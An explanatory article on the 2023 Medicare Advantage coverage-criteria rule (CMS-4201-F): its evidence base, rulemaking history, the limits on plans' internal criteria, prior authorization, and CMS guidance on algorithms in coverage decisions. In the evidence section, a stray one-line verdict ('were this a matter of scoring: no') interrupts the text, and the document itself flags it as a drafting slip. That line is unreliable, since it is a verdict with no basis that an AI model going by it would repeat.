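# The 2023 Medicare Advantage Rule on Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management (CMS-4201-F)

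## Why did CMS write this rule, and how was it drafted?

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued CMS-4201-F in April 2023. The regulation limits the grounds on which private Medicare Advantage plans may refuse to cover care. Since January 1, 2024, plans have had to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may add their own criteria only where those are incomplete, and they must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. These provisions are part of a much longer document, CMS's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023), which also changed the rules on marketing, quality ratings and drug coverage.

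### How Medicare Advantage differs from Traditional Medicare

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In Traditional Medicare, the government pays for hospital services (Part A) and medical services such as doctors' visits (Part B). A beneficiary can instead join a Medicare Advantage (MA) plan, offered by a private company (the MA organization) under a contract with CMS. Every MA plan must cover basic benefits, which are the Part A and Part B services with a few exceptions such as hospice care. It may add supplemental benefits, such as a gym membership, and may require members to use a network of providers. By September 2022, 29.6 million people, nearly 46% of all beneficiaries, had enrolled in MA plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Limits on Prior Authorization Urged for Private Medicare Plans* (2022).

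Traditional Medicare generally pays providers for the care they deliver. CMS pays an MA organization a fixed amount per enrollee, however much care that person uses, so the company keeps what it does not spend. That gives it a reason to avoid waste, which is much of the point of the arrangement, but also a reason to refuse care that a patient needs. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General called this incentive a central concern in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report CMS relied on heavily to explain the rule. A single decision can involve a large sum. In 2018, Traditional Medicare paid an average of $20,124 for a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, $11,592 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $3,089 for home health services.

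Neither Traditional Medicare nor Medicare Advantage pays for everything a doctor orders. By statute, a service must be reasonable and necessary, generally for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. A plan's decision about whether a service meets that standard for a particular patient is called a medical necessity determination. For some services, CMS has published a national coverage determination (NCD), which sets out when Medicare covers the service nationwide. The regional contractors that process Traditional Medicare's claims also publish local coverage determinations (LCDs) for their own areas, but many services have neither an NCD nor an LCD.

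An MA plan may require prior authorization, which means the provider must get the plan's approval before giving a service. Otherwise, the plan reviews the claim when the provider asks for payment. Both are forms of utilization management, the methods a plan uses to control the use of services. In 2018, MA organizations denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests (5% of the total) and 56.2 million payment requests (9.5%), according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

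### What plans could do before 2024

Long before 2023, CMS had told plans not to be stricter than Traditional Medicare. Section 10.16 in chapter 4 of its Medicare Managed Care Manual, a guidance document, required plans' internal policies to use criteria "no more restrictive" than Medicare's national and local coverage policies. Within that limit, a plan could write its own clinical criteria or buy commercial criteria such as InterQual or MCG.

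The meaning of "more restrictive" was unclear. In one case that the HHS Office of Inspector General examined, a plan refused a CT scan because the patient had not first had an x-ray. The NCD for CT scans expressly rules out any general requirement to try other tests first, so the plan's condition looks stricter than Medicare's. But CMS officials told the investigators that plans could add criteria as long as these were evidence-based and did not "contradict" Medicare's rules, and an x-ray requirement might have met that standard. The investigators concluded that they could not tell which of the denials in their files CMS would consider improper.

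Plans seem to have been just as divided. CMS later acknowledged that some MA organizations may have taken the manual to mean they could refuse care only under Traditional Medicare's criteria. Others may have thought they could refuse a service under an internal guideline if they steered the patient to another clinically appropriate covered service.

A June 2000 rule gave the second reading some support. In it, CMS required plans to cover Part A and Part B services on the same conditions as Traditional Medicare, but let them choose how to provide a covered service that could be delivered in more than one way or by more than one type of practitioner. A company could read that as permission to send a patient home with visiting nurses when the hospital doctor had ordered a nursing facility. The 2023 rule deliberately narrows the choice. Plans still decide who provides care, through their networks,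 but they may no longer redirect a patient to a different setting if the patient meets Medicare's criteria for the one the doctor ordered.

### The evidence of improper denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General measured how often plans refused care that Traditional Medicare would have covered. It collected all of the roughly 283,000 denials that 15 of the largest MA organizations issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019. Together, these organizations had nearly 80% of all MA enrollees. It then drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. After it removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and a physician also read the records in 162 cases that depended on medical necessity. A service counted as necessary only if a panel of three physicians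 agreed.

An estimated 13% of the prior authorization denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. An estimated 18% of the payment denials (11.7% to 26.8%) were for claims that met both Medicare's coverage rules and the plan's own billing rules. If every week of 2019 had been like the first week of June, these 15 companies would have refused about 85,000 valid prior authorization requests that year. These percentages are shares of denials. At the 2018 denial rate of 5%, plans would have refused valid requests in roughly 7 of every 1,000 prior authorization requests.

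The causes of the denials matter more for the rule than the totals do. In the prior authorization cases, the reviewers often found that a plan had applied clinical criteria absent from Medicare's rules. One plan refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, but the applicable local coverage determination (LCD) contains no such limit. Another refused a follow-up MRI of an adrenal lesion, saying that a lesion under 2 cm could wait a year. In other cases, the plan demanded documents that it did not need or already had. Most of the payment denials came from ordinary mistakes, such as a plan's reviewer overlooking a file or a claims system having the wrong settings.

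The report recommended that CMS issue new guidance on plans' clinical criteria, update its audits, and direct plans to fix the sources of manual and system errors. CMS agreed to all three recommendations. On clinical criteria, it went further than guidance and wrote a regulation.

CMS also cited *Coverage Denials* (2022), a *Health Affairs* study of one large insurer's MA claims from 2014 to 2019. The study found that the insurer had denied 1.40% of services and 0.68% of spending as not medically necessary, about $60 per beneficiary a year. HFMA's *Coverage denials based on medical necessity are far more likely to arise* (2022) reported that the insurer was Aetna. CMS said 15% of the denials were tied to additional plan criteria and called this result similar to the Inspector General's.

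The two figures are close but measure different things. The 13% is the share of prior authorization denials that conflicted with Medicare's rules, for whatever reason, while the 15% is the share of claim denials that rested on the insurer's own criteria. The article from HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same study, that Traditional Medicare's own rules were the more likely source of a denial. So the study shows that plans' own criteria led to some denials, but it is weaker corroboration than CMS suggested.

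Several commenters on the proposed rule disputed the evidence behind it. One said that 250 denials from a short period could not show how prior authorization worked across the program, and that an analysis of CMS data by the health policy organization KFF had different findings. Others argued that the Inspector General had found only a small percentage of improper denials, or that these denials resulted from human error, which new criteria would do little to prevent.

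CMS replied that the KFF data were counts reported for each contract, without the reasons for denial, whereas the Inspector General's reviewers had read the case files. It said human error explained the payment denials but not the prior authorization denials. It added that clearer rules would still be important even if only a few organizations used stricter criteria than Traditional Medicare.

I would put the balance as follows, were this a matter of scoring: no.

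*[Correction: the one-line paragraph just above is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]*

The confidence interval partly answers the complaint about sample size, since even its lower end is almost 9%. The choice of period is a better objection, and *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* cautions that one week in 2019 cannot represent all plans or years. Neither side in this exchange mentioned that the HHS Office of Inspector General had too few cases to project the causes of denial beyond its sample, so nobody could estimate how many improper denials came from internal criteria, the cause that the rule addresses. The critics were largely right about payment denials, because a rule about criteria does little to prevent denials caused by overlooked documents.

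### From request for information to final rule

The public part of the process began on August 1, 2022, when CMS (2022) published a request for information on the MA program. Responses were due by August 31 and might be used in future rules. The questions covered plans' use of prior authorization and other utilization management techniques, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy. CMS received nearly 4,000 comments, according to AIS Health's *RFI Commenters Envision More Plan Flexibility, Improved Transparency in MA* (2022). Providers, medical groups and consumer advocates used the request to press for strong action.

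The proposed rule became available for public inspection on December 14, 2022. CMS received nearly 1,000 pieces of correspondence by the deadline, addressing the whole package and not only the coverage provisions. One commenter objected that CMS had counted the 60-day comment period from the inspection date rather than from publication in the Federal Register. CMS replied that this satisfied the statute. CMS (2023) announced the final rule in a fact sheet on April 5, 2023. The rule was published on April 12 and took effect on June 5, and its coverage provisions applied from January 1, 2024.

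Some commenters wanted more time to comply, citing the need for new contracts, staff and systems. Several proposed waiting until 2026, to match a separate proposal on electronic prior authorization. CMS refused, reasoning that plans already had processes for deciding medical necessity and that enrollees should get the coverage they were entitled to as soon as possible.

CMS acknowledged that the rule would burden plans but said it could not quantify the burden because it did not know how many organizations already did what the rule required. To estimate the burden of the limits on prior authorization, it would also have needed proprietary data on how often each plan used prior authorization and for which services. CMS asked for information, and commenters said the effort would be significant but gave no estimates.

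### The legal basis

CMS based the rule on the Social Security Act. Section 1852(a) requires MA plans to provide Part A and Part B benefits, section 1856(b) lets CMS set standards to carry out the program, and section 1857(e)(1) lets it add contract terms that are necessary, appropriate and consistent with the statute. CMS also cited its power under section 1854(a)(6)(B) to negotiate plans' bids, which in its view would support minimum coverage requirements even if the other provisions did not.

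Commenters raised two legal objections. The first was that CMS could not restrict prior authorization and other procedures for controlling utilization because the Act mentions them. CMS answered that plans could keep using prior authorization, subject to limits that protect access to covered benefits. It conceded that it did not believe it had authority to impose a sweeping ban on prior authorization.

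The other objection, raised by some commenters, was that Traditional Medicare's hospital admission criteria were payment rules, which CMS could not impose because the Act forbids it to dictate the prices that plans and their providers agree on. CMS replied that the distinction between coverage and payment rules does not carry over to MA, where paying for a service is one of the ways a plan covers it. In CMS's view, the rule determines what enrollees receive, and plans and providers still set the price by contract.

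### What changed between the proposal and the final text

CMS kept the structure of its proposal but revised four points of substance.

| Subject | Proposed text | Final text | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan's own criteria | Permits them where Medicare's criteria are "not fully established," without defining the phrase | Defines the phrase through three situations | Commenters who found Medicare's criteria too general and asked for clarity |
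| Publication | Attaches the words "publicly accessible" only to the summary of evidence | Extends them to the criteria, the list of sources and the rationale | A drafting error that CMS corrected; a few commenters had also asked for publication of the criteria |
| Hospital admissions | Refers to Medicare's admission criteria | Also names the inpatient-only list, the procedures that Medicare pays for only on an inpatient basis | Several commenters who wanted an explicit statement |
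| Duration of an approval | The entire approved course of treatment | As long as medically necessary, given the coverage criteria, the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation | Commenters who feared open-ended treatment or wanted clearer terms |

The definition of "not fully established" matters most, and it probably helped the plans. It covers three situations, two of which CMS had already described in December: an NCD or LCD expressly allows further coverage, or Medicare has no criteria. CMS added the third in response to comments. It lets a plan add criteria when it needs them to interpret or supplement a general Medicare provision so that it can decide cases consistently. CMS accepted that Medicare's guidelines cannot address every case, and that Traditional Medicare's own contractors may consult evidence-based guidelines. A plan that uses this third option must show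 that the clinical benefits of its criteria are highly likely to outweigh any harms, including harm from delayed care.

The new wording on approvals was also a compromise. Most commenters on that provision supported the proposal, and some complained that plans approved treatment in increments with no clinical justification. Others warned that an approval for a whole course of treatment could outlast the patient's need for it. CMS said it revised the wording in response to concerns that the proposal did not sufficiently define how long a "course of treatment" should last. The final text still sets no minimum or maximum number of days.

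## When may a plan use coverage criteria of its own?

Under 42 CFR 422.101(b), the regulation that ties a plan to Traditional Medicare's coverage rules, the plan must look first at Medicare's own criteria. If those fully establish when Medicare covers a service, the plan must apply them without adding its own. If they do not, the plan may use internal coverage criteria, provided that it supports them with good published evidence and posts them publicly. CMS explained how it interprets these steps in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a guidance memo it sent to plans on February 6, 2024.

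### When Medicare has already settled the question

When Medicare statutes, regulations, NCDs, or the LCDs that apply in the plan's service area set complete coverage criteria, a plan may not refuse a basic benefit on any other clinical ground. It can still refuse for reasons unrelated to clinical criteria, such as network limitations or a provider's failure to comply with prior authorization requirements.

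A plan can add its own criteria only where Medicare's criteria leave a gap. In one case in the Inspector General's files, a plan required an x-ray before a CT scan. That requirement would not be allowed now, however good the evidence for it, because the NCD for CT scans leaves no gap on prior tests.

An LCD determines Medicare coverage only in its own region. A plan in Ohio, for example, cannot treat an LCD written for Texas as Medicare policy. It may adopt the same wording, but CMS then treats the text as the plan's internal criteria, which must meet all the evidence and publication requirements. This prevents a plan from searching the country for the strictest LCD and presenting it as Medicare's own policy, though it is slightly odd because a Medicare contractor has presumably already reviewed the evidence.

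The choice of setting after a hospital stay probably involves the most money. If a hospital physician orders care in a skilled nursing facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for admission there, the plan cannot deny that care because it thinks home health services would be enough. It may only try to persuade the patient to choose home health instead. At the 2018 averages in Traditional Medicare, the difference between the two was about $8,500 a case.

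A plan may still refuse the nursing facility if the patient does not meet Traditional Medicare's criteria, or does not meet the plan's internal criteria "when applicable and authorized" by the regulation. So a plan that wants to be stricter than Traditional Medicare about nursing facilities has to argue that Medicare's regulations on them are incomplete.

### Hospital admissions

For inpatient care, the governing text is a regulation, 42 CFR 412.3, and plans must follow it. A plan has to cover an inpatient admission in any of three cases:

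- The admitting physician expects the patient to need hospital care that crosses two midnights (the two-midnight benchmark).
- The physician expects a shorter stay but decides, from complex medical factors in the record, that the patient needs inpatient care anyway (the case-by-case exception).
- The patient is having a procedure on Medicare's inpatient-only list.

The benchmark depends on what the physician expected at the time of admission, not on whether the patient actually stayed two midnights. For example, a physician may expect a patient who arrives with severe pneumonia on a Monday evening to need three nights of treatment. If she recovers unusually fast and the hospital discharges her on Tuesday afternoon, the plan cannot refuse the admission on the grounds that she stayed only one night. The plan may ask whether the physician's expectation was reasonable given the record, but CMS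 says the plan should defer to the physician if the expectation was reasonable.

The similarly named two-midnight presumption does not bind plans. Under that presumption, the contractors who audit Traditional Medicare's claims after payment treat a stay as appropriate for inpatient payment if it crossed two midnights after the admission order, and they generally look elsewhere for errors. An MA plan may still review a four-night stay before, during or after the admission, but it must judge the stay by the criteria in section 412.3, so hospitals now have a standard for settling disputes.

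The commenters who objected that the admission criteria are payment rules had some basis in the text, since section 422.101(b)(2) itself describes them as payment criteria. A patient may also receive much the same treatment in the same bed whether the hospital classes her as an inpatient or as an outpatient under observation. CMS rejected the distinction between payment and coverage rules for MA, so a plan must follow Medicare's criteria on whether an inpatient stay is covered, though it can still negotiate the price. Under CMS's memo, Traditional Medicare's rule on whether a nursing facility's daily rate resets when a patient leaves and returns within three days does not apply to a plan's contracted facilities, because their contracts set the rates.

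### When Medicare's criteria are incomplete

Section 422.101(b)(6)(i) labels the three situations in which Medicare's criteria are not fully established:

- **(A)** A general provision needs interpreting or supplementing for consistent decisions.
- **(B)** An NCD or LCD explicitly allows further coverage.
- **(C)** Medicare has no criteria for the service.

Circumstance (B) has the clearest limits. If an NCD lists four conditions for which Medicare covers a test and expressly allows coverage for others, a plan can write criteria for the others. It cannot add requirements for the four listed conditions, because that would change Medicare's criteria.

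The border between (A) and (C) is harder to find. The statute has a very general requirement that every service be reasonable and necessary. A plan writing criteria for a service with no NCD or LCD could therefore say that it is interpreting the statute, under (A), or that it is filling a complete absence of criteria, under (C). Only (A) carries an additional test of clinical benefit and harm, so the regulation, read literally, requires more of a plan that elaborates on an existing Medicare provision than of one that starts from nothing.

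CMS seems to have noticed the difficulty. It wrote in the memo that "all internal coverage criteria should clearly and explicitly support patient safety" before a plan uses them. That would extend something like the benefit test to (B) and (C). But the sentence is guidance, and a plan could fairly reply that the regulation requires the formal showing only for (A).

### Requirements to try something else first

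Plans often control costs by making patients try a cheaper test or treatment before a more expensive one. In the rulemaking, CMS treated such a requirement as an internal coverage criterion. If Medicare's criteria are complete and do not require the cheaper option first, a plan cannot require it either.

Where Medicare's coverage criteria are incomplete, a plan can require patients to try another treatment first, but this requirement needs the same support as any other criterion. If a specialty society's guideline recommends physical therapy before a particular operation, a plan could in principle base a criterion on that recommendation. It could not lengthen the recommended course from six weeks to twelve, because CMS does not let plans change the substance of the guidelines they rely on.

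Drugs covered under Part B, mostly those that a clinician injects or infuses, are an exception. A separate regulation, 42 CFR 422.136, allows plans to use step therapy for them, which means requiring a patient to try a preferred drug before the plan covers another. Plans may require this only of patients who are starting a drug, and must look back at least 365 days to check that a patient is not already receiving it.

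### What evidence a plan needs

Internal criteria must rest on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature. Under CMS's definitions, the guidelines must come from organizations that represent clinical medical specialties and must address the treatment of specific diseases or conditions. Acceptable literature includes large systematic reviews or meta-analyses, large randomized controlled trials, and prospective cohort studies, which follow groups of patients forward in time. A trial or cohort study must have clear results, be published in a peer-reviewed journal, and be designed to answer the relevant clinical question.

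That list does not include retrospective analyses of claims, small case series, or the opinion of a plan's own medical staff. Insurers have more claims data than any other kind of evidence. But even if a plan knows that few of its members benefited from a second scan within a year, it cannot adopt a criterion limiting such scans unless guidelines or studies of the listed kinds support the limit.

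A plan cannot write its own criterion if the evidence for it does not exist, even where Medicare has none. When a new device or a rare disease has few large trials, the plan may have no general criteria at all. It does not have to approve every request, but it must use the patient's history and records to decide whether the service is reasonable and necessary for that patient.

### Weighing benefit against harm

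A plan that relies on (A) must show that the benefits of having the criterion are "highly likely to outweigh" the harms, compared with not having it. Showing that a treatment is sometimes unnecessary, or that denying it saves money, does not meet this test.

CMS gave a hypothetical example involving the NCD on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which leaves the choice of a contrast-enhanced technique to the physician, based on clinical information about each patient. Some patients are hypersensitive to gadolinium, a common contrast agent. A plan might therefore cover gadolinium-enhanced MRI for a patient with a history of such reactions only if the patient first receives suitable pretreatment.

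The benefit is that patients avoid an allergic reaction, which could be fatal for some. The harms are that a scan without contrast may miss a disease or have to be repeated, and that the criterion could delay an urgent diagnosis. CMS suggests that the plan weigh how common each outcome is, how severe it is, how often restricted access delays diagnosis of specific conditions, and how patients fare with pretreatment. The criterion should also cover only the people it could benefit, here those with a history of hypersensitivity who have an order for a gadolinium scan, so a plan could not use the same reasoning to restrict contrast for everyone.

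The example is favorable to plans because the criterion protects the patient from a drug reaction. Most disputed criteria concern whether a patient is sick enough for a service, or whether a cheaper one would do. The clinical benefit of refusing is much harder to identify in those cases, and CMS does not let a plan simply assume that coverage criteria in general are good for patients. CMS gives no numerical threshold for "highly likely," so two careful reviewers could reach different answers from the same studies.

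### Publication and commercial criteria

The regulation does not specify how a plan should publish its criteria, evidence and reasons. When plans asked what "publicly accessible" meant, CMS answered that the material must be on a website, free and without a subscription. It must be open to everyone, including researchers and doctors with no connection to the plan. A vendor may host it if readers can reach the vendor's site from the plan's.

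CMS allows a site to ask for one or two pieces of basic information before showing the criteria. It was more worried about plans that use several utilization management vendors and post a link to each, since a reader might have to search them all to learn what the plan requires. CMS did not prohibit this, but said it might return to the issue.

The rule lets plans keep using InterQual and MCG, the commercial criteria that many of them license, but now treats their contents as the plan's internal criteria. A plan can therefore use them to add conditions only in the three permitted circumstances. An InterQual or MCG threshold for hospital admission cannot replace the two-midnight benchmark, however widely hospitals and insurers use that threshold.

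A plan also cannot rely on the vendor's reputation as evidence. CMS says that a reference to "a book, website, or third-party criteria" is insufficient unless the plan also describes and cites the underlying guidelines or studies. That is a considerable demand on a company that sells access to proprietary criteria. The plan has the legal duty, so it cannot excuse a missing rationale by saying that the vendor holds it.

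### The objection that the rule impedes managed care

Plans objected that these limits undermine the purpose of managed care. If a plan must cover whatever Traditional Medicare would, it loses much of its ability to steer patients toward cheaper care that is equally good, and the savings from doing so help pay for supplemental benefits.

CMS replied that a plan can manage care without withholding a basic benefit. It can still build a network, require prior authorization, coordinate treatment and offer alternatives that the enrollee is free to accept. In the memo, CMS added that flexibility to deliver care cost-effectively "does not replace the obligation" to cover basic benefits.

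I think CMS has the stronger legal argument, but plans will still have to pay for some unnecessary stays, because some patients who meet the criteria for a nursing facility would do just as well at home. CMS accepted that expense to prevent plans from sending home patients who need the facility. How worthwhile this is depends on how often plans were right to redirect patients, which the Inspector General's review did not measure.

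### Is "interpret or supplement" too wide?

Circumstance (A) may be the more serious threat to the rule, because Medicare's regulations are full of general language. Section 412.3, for instance, refers to "complex medical factors" without saying how abnormal a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level must be. A plan could argue that its reviewers need numerical thresholds to apply the phrase consistently, and almost any threshold makes decisions more consistent. The plan does not need CMS's approval before using such a criterion.

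The conditions attached to (A) are demanding, though. The plan must identify the provision it is interpreting, cite evidence of the required quality and show the balance of benefit and harm. Few large trials have measured what happens to patients when an insurer applies a particular admission threshold, so many admission criteria would probably fail if CMS enforced the wording strictly. A threshold that overrode a physician's reasonable expectation of a two-midnight stay would also conflict with section 412.3 itself, so the plan could not defend it as interpretation.

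So a plan can easily invoke (A) but will find it hard to satisfy, and how much (A) allows in practice depends on whether anyone checks the published rationales. A plan could also avoid (A) because the 2023 rule never defined "internal coverage criteria." It could describe a checklist or a piece of software as only an aid to its reviewers, and conclude that it had no criteria to justify or publish.

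### What CMS has proposed since

CMS tried to close that gap on November 26, 2024, in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes*. The proposal defined internal coverage criteria as any policies, measures, tools or guidelines that a plan relies on to determine medical necessity and that Medicare's rules do not expressly state. The definition covered criteria developed by either the plan or a third party. *CMS seeks to improve care and access for Medicare Advantage enrollees* (2025), from ASTRO, the radiation oncologists' professional society, said the aim was a uniform interpretation across all MA organizations.

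The proposal would also have tightened the limits by letting a plan use (A) only to interpret or supplement the plain language of existing Medicare criteria. It would have barred criteria that had no clinical benefit and existed only to reduce utilization, as well as criteria that denied coverage automatically without an individual decision. Plans would have had to post a list of every service to which they applied internal criteria.

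The American Hospital Association urged CMS to finalize the consumer protections, and the Medicare Rights Center, which advises people with Medicare, applauded the proposals on internal criteria and inpatient settings. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2025) was more cautious, reminding its members that the incoming administration could still change the rule.

CMS left the definition and the new limits out of the final rule it announced on April 4, 2025, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025), and deferred them to possible later rulemaking. The 2023 wording therefore stayed in force, and it remained unclear what counts as a criterion.

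When CMS issued the 2024 proposal, it was also working to collect plans' reasons for their coverage decisions (CMS, 2024). In a separate data collection, CMS asks MA organizations to report their internal criteria directly to the agency. That could help CMS find criteria that a plan has posted badly or not at all, but it gives enrollees and doctors no new right to see them.

Later rulemaking has concentrated on other subjects. The summary of CMS's proposed rule, *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025), lists marketing, drug coverage, enrollment and special needs plans, but not coverage criteria. CMS (2026) announced the final rule on April 2, 2026, and it also made "certain contract year 2026" changes. It is therefore safer to check the 2023 wording of section 422.101(b)(6) against the final rule before relying on it in a dispute about 2027 coverage.

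On November 20, 2026, CMS proposed a large package of changes for contract year 2028. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) leads with the money at stake in quality ratings. *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) lists changes to networks, cost sharing and electronic prior authorization transactions, among others. It mentions no change to internal criteria, but a short news summary of such a long rule could easily omit one. The public can comment until late January 2027.

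## How must a plan decide an individual case, and what may an algorithm do?

A plan with the right criteria still has to apply them to a particular patient. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c)(1), it must base every medical necessity determination on all of the following:

- **(A)** the coverage criteria that the regulation permits, and no others
- **(B)** whether the service is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute
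- **(C)** the patient's medical history (such as diagnoses and functional status), physician recommendations and clinical notes
- **(D)** the involvement of the plan's medical director, where appropriate

Most of this was already in the managed care manual. CMS turned the guidance into regulation and tied it to the new limits on coverage criteria.

Element (C) makes the decision depend on the individual patient. For example, two patients may leave the hospital with the same hip fracture, but a reviewer who looks only at the diagnosis would miss that one of them also has an infected wound that needs a nurse every day.

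The treating doctor's view is not decisive. Some commenters wanted it to be the primary factor in admissions and transfers where no NCD or LCD exists, but CMS replied only that plans must consider it. Other commenters complained that medical directors often decide without up-to-date patient data, and asked CMS to make the director personally review everything the plan holds. CMS thought this unnecessary because element (C) already requires the plan's reviewing staff to look at the patient's records.

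### Who must review a denial

If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary, section 422.566(d) requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review the case before the plan issues its decision. The 2023 rule added that the reviewer must have expertise in the field of medicine or health care appropriate to the service. The reviewer does not need to have the same specialty as the treating doctor.

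The requirement applies only to adverse decisions. Section 422.566(d) does not stop software from approving a request without a clinician seeing it, but it does stop software from issuing a medical necessity denial that way.

Some plans seem to have tried to avoid the requirement by relabeling their decisions. CMS had heard that plans routinely refused to pay for inpatient care after the fact and called these refusals "payment" reviews rather than medical necessity decisions. CMS disagreed, because a plan that pays for outpatient care when the hospital provided inpatient care has refused a level of service. That makes the refusal an organization determination, the formal term for a coverage decision that can be appealed. If the refusal is based on medical necessity, an expert must review it before the plan issues it.

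The plan must also give the enrollee specific reasons in writing. If it relied on an internal criterion, CMS expects the notice to state that criterion clearly, so that the patient or doctor knows what to contest.

### What prior authorization is for

Under section 422.138, coordinated care plans (MA plans that work through provider networks) may use prior authorization for basic benefits only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criterion, or to ensure that a service is medically necessary. They cannot require it for emergency care, urgently needed care or stabilization services, and preferred provider organization (PPO) plans cannot require it for out-of-network care.

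CMS gave acupuncture as an example. An NCD covers up to 12 visits in 90 days for chronic lower back pain that has no identifiable systemic cause. A plan may require prior authorization to check that the pain does not have a systemic cause, such as metastatic cancer or an infection, because the NCD itself makes that distinction.

Some commenters wanted CMS to ban prior authorization for certain services. CMS said that such a ban would need study first. A plan can therefore still require prior authorization for a service it almost never refuses, provided it is checking a genuine medical criterion and its utilization management committee has approved the prior authorization policy.

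### How long an approval lasts

Under section 422.112(b)(8), an approval for a course of treatment must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary.

CMS illustrated this with a patient who has type 1 diabetes and whose provider orders three months of insulin by pump. The NCD requires the treating physician to see pump patients at least every three months, so a three-month approval is appropriate. A shorter approval might be justified if the patient's history and the provider indicated possible complications. But a plan may not set a blanket duration for its own convenience. If it approves less time than the provider requested because it considers the rest unnecessary, it has made an adverse decision that requires expert review.

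According to CMS, a plan also may not require a new authorization when a patient leaves a skilled nursing facility and returns within three consecutive calendar days for the same course of treatment.

### When a plan may go back on an approval

Ordinarily, a plan may reopen a coverage decision within one year for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time if it has reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. But if the plan approved a service in advance, section 422.138(c) prohibits it from later denying that service as medically unnecessary, even within the first year, unless it can show good cause or fraud.

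Several commenters worried that plans would interpret "good cause" too broadly, so CMS added a reference to the regulation that defines it. That definition includes new and material evidence, as well as obvious error in the original decision. Including new evidence created a problem for hospitals, because a patient's condition almost always produces new evidence after admission. A plan could argue that a patient's quick recovery showed she had never needed inpatient care.

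CMS dealt with this in the final rule it announced in April 2025. Once a plan has approved an inpatient admission, it can no longer use clinical information gathered after the approval as new evidence for reopening it. The plan can still reopen the approval for obvious error or fraud. The change fits the admission standard, which depends on what the physician reasonably expected at the time, but it does not help a hospital that never obtained an approval.

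### Patients who change plans during treatment

A coordinated care plan may not require prior authorization for a new enrollee's active course of treatment for at least the first 90 days, even if the provider is out of network. This applies whether a previous plan or Traditional Medicare was covering the treatment. "Active" means the patient is seeing the provider and following the prescribed course. An active course can include an operation already scheduled when the patient joins.

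In CMS's example, a patient changes plans 30 days into a 60-day treatment. The new plan cannot require prior authorization for the remaining 30 days. Once the treatment ends, the plan may require authorization for any later treatment, even within the patient's first 90 days in the plan.

Some commenters thought 30 days would be enough, and objected to CMS's comparison with the 90-day transition for prescription drugs, which often cost less than medical services. CMS answered that the drug rule requires plans to pay, whereas this one only suspends prior authorization.

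Under that answer, the new plan cannot refuse payment on the grounds that nobody obtained its approval or that the provider is outside the network, but it may still review the treatment against permissible coverage criteria and refuse payment if the criteria aren't met. This is a weakness in the protection, because a patient who continues treatment without interruption could still face a denial afterward.

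### How the rule applies to software

The regulation's requirements for individual decisions do not mention artificial intelligence. CMS addressed the subject briefly in the preamble, the explanation published with the 2023 rule, while discussing commercial products such as InterQual. It wrote that plans must base their decisions on the specific person's circumstances, "as opposed to using an algorithm or software that doesn't account for" them.

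Plans then asked whether they could use algorithms. In the 2024 guidance memo, CMS said they could use them to assist with coverage decisions, and it counted both simple if-then flow charts and predictive models as algorithms. The MA organization remains responsible for making sure that the result complies with the rules.

The main restriction, under section 422.101(c), is that a plan's algorithm may not determine coverage from a larger data set of other patients instead of from the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes. Every predictive model learns from a larger data set, but a tool that also takes account of the patient's record is not automatically forbidden. The memo does not say how much influence the tool's prediction may have. A plan also cannot use an algorithm alone to refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay.

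Software also cannot introduce criteria that the plan has not published and supported with evidence. Suppose a model learns from past claims that patients over 85 with dementia tend to have short rehabilitation stays, and starts flagging them for denial. The plan would in effect be applying an age and dementia criterion that is not on its website. If retraining causes the model to reject in June a patient it would have passed in March, the plan has changed its criteria without updating the published version. CMS explicitly rules out using AI to shift criteria over time.

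CMS was also concerned about discrimination, so its memo told plans to check, before they start using a tool, that it does not create new biases or perpetuate existing ones. The memo does not prescribe a test for this. A model trained on records in which one racial group received shorter stays, for example, could predict shorter stays for that group.

Section 422.101(c)(1) binds plans, as does the ban on discrimination in section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which the memo cites. The preamble and the memo show how CMS interprets the law and what its auditors are likely to look for, but they cannot add to plans' legal duties.

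Most of the memo's limits on AI follow closely from the regulation, but the statement that software "should only be used to ensure fidelity with the posted internal coverage criteria" probably goes too far. Taken literally, it would prevent a plan from using software to check a request against Medicare's own criteria or to predict a length of stay, even though the same answer expressly allows the latter.

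### A predicted stay of 16 days

Suppose a 79-year-old woman enters a skilled nursing facility after hip surgery, and her plan's software predicts that she will stay 16 days.

The plan may use that number for planning, such as scheduling a review for day 13 or starting to arrange equipment and home visits. It cannot treat day 16 as the end of her coverage. CMS requires the plan to reassess her condition and find that she no longer meets the level-of-care requirements for the facility before it issues a notice ending coverage. If the reassessment shows that she still needs skilled care there every day, coverage continues past day 16. If she no longer needs that care on day 11, the plan can end coverage early, because the prediction does not guarantee her 16 days.

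The plan could also use the prediction in its initial approval. If her doctor requests 25 days and the plan approves 16, it has partly denied the request. A clinician with suitable expertise must review the case before the plan issues that decision, and the plan must justify the shorter period by her condition and the applicable criteria, not by the software's output alone.

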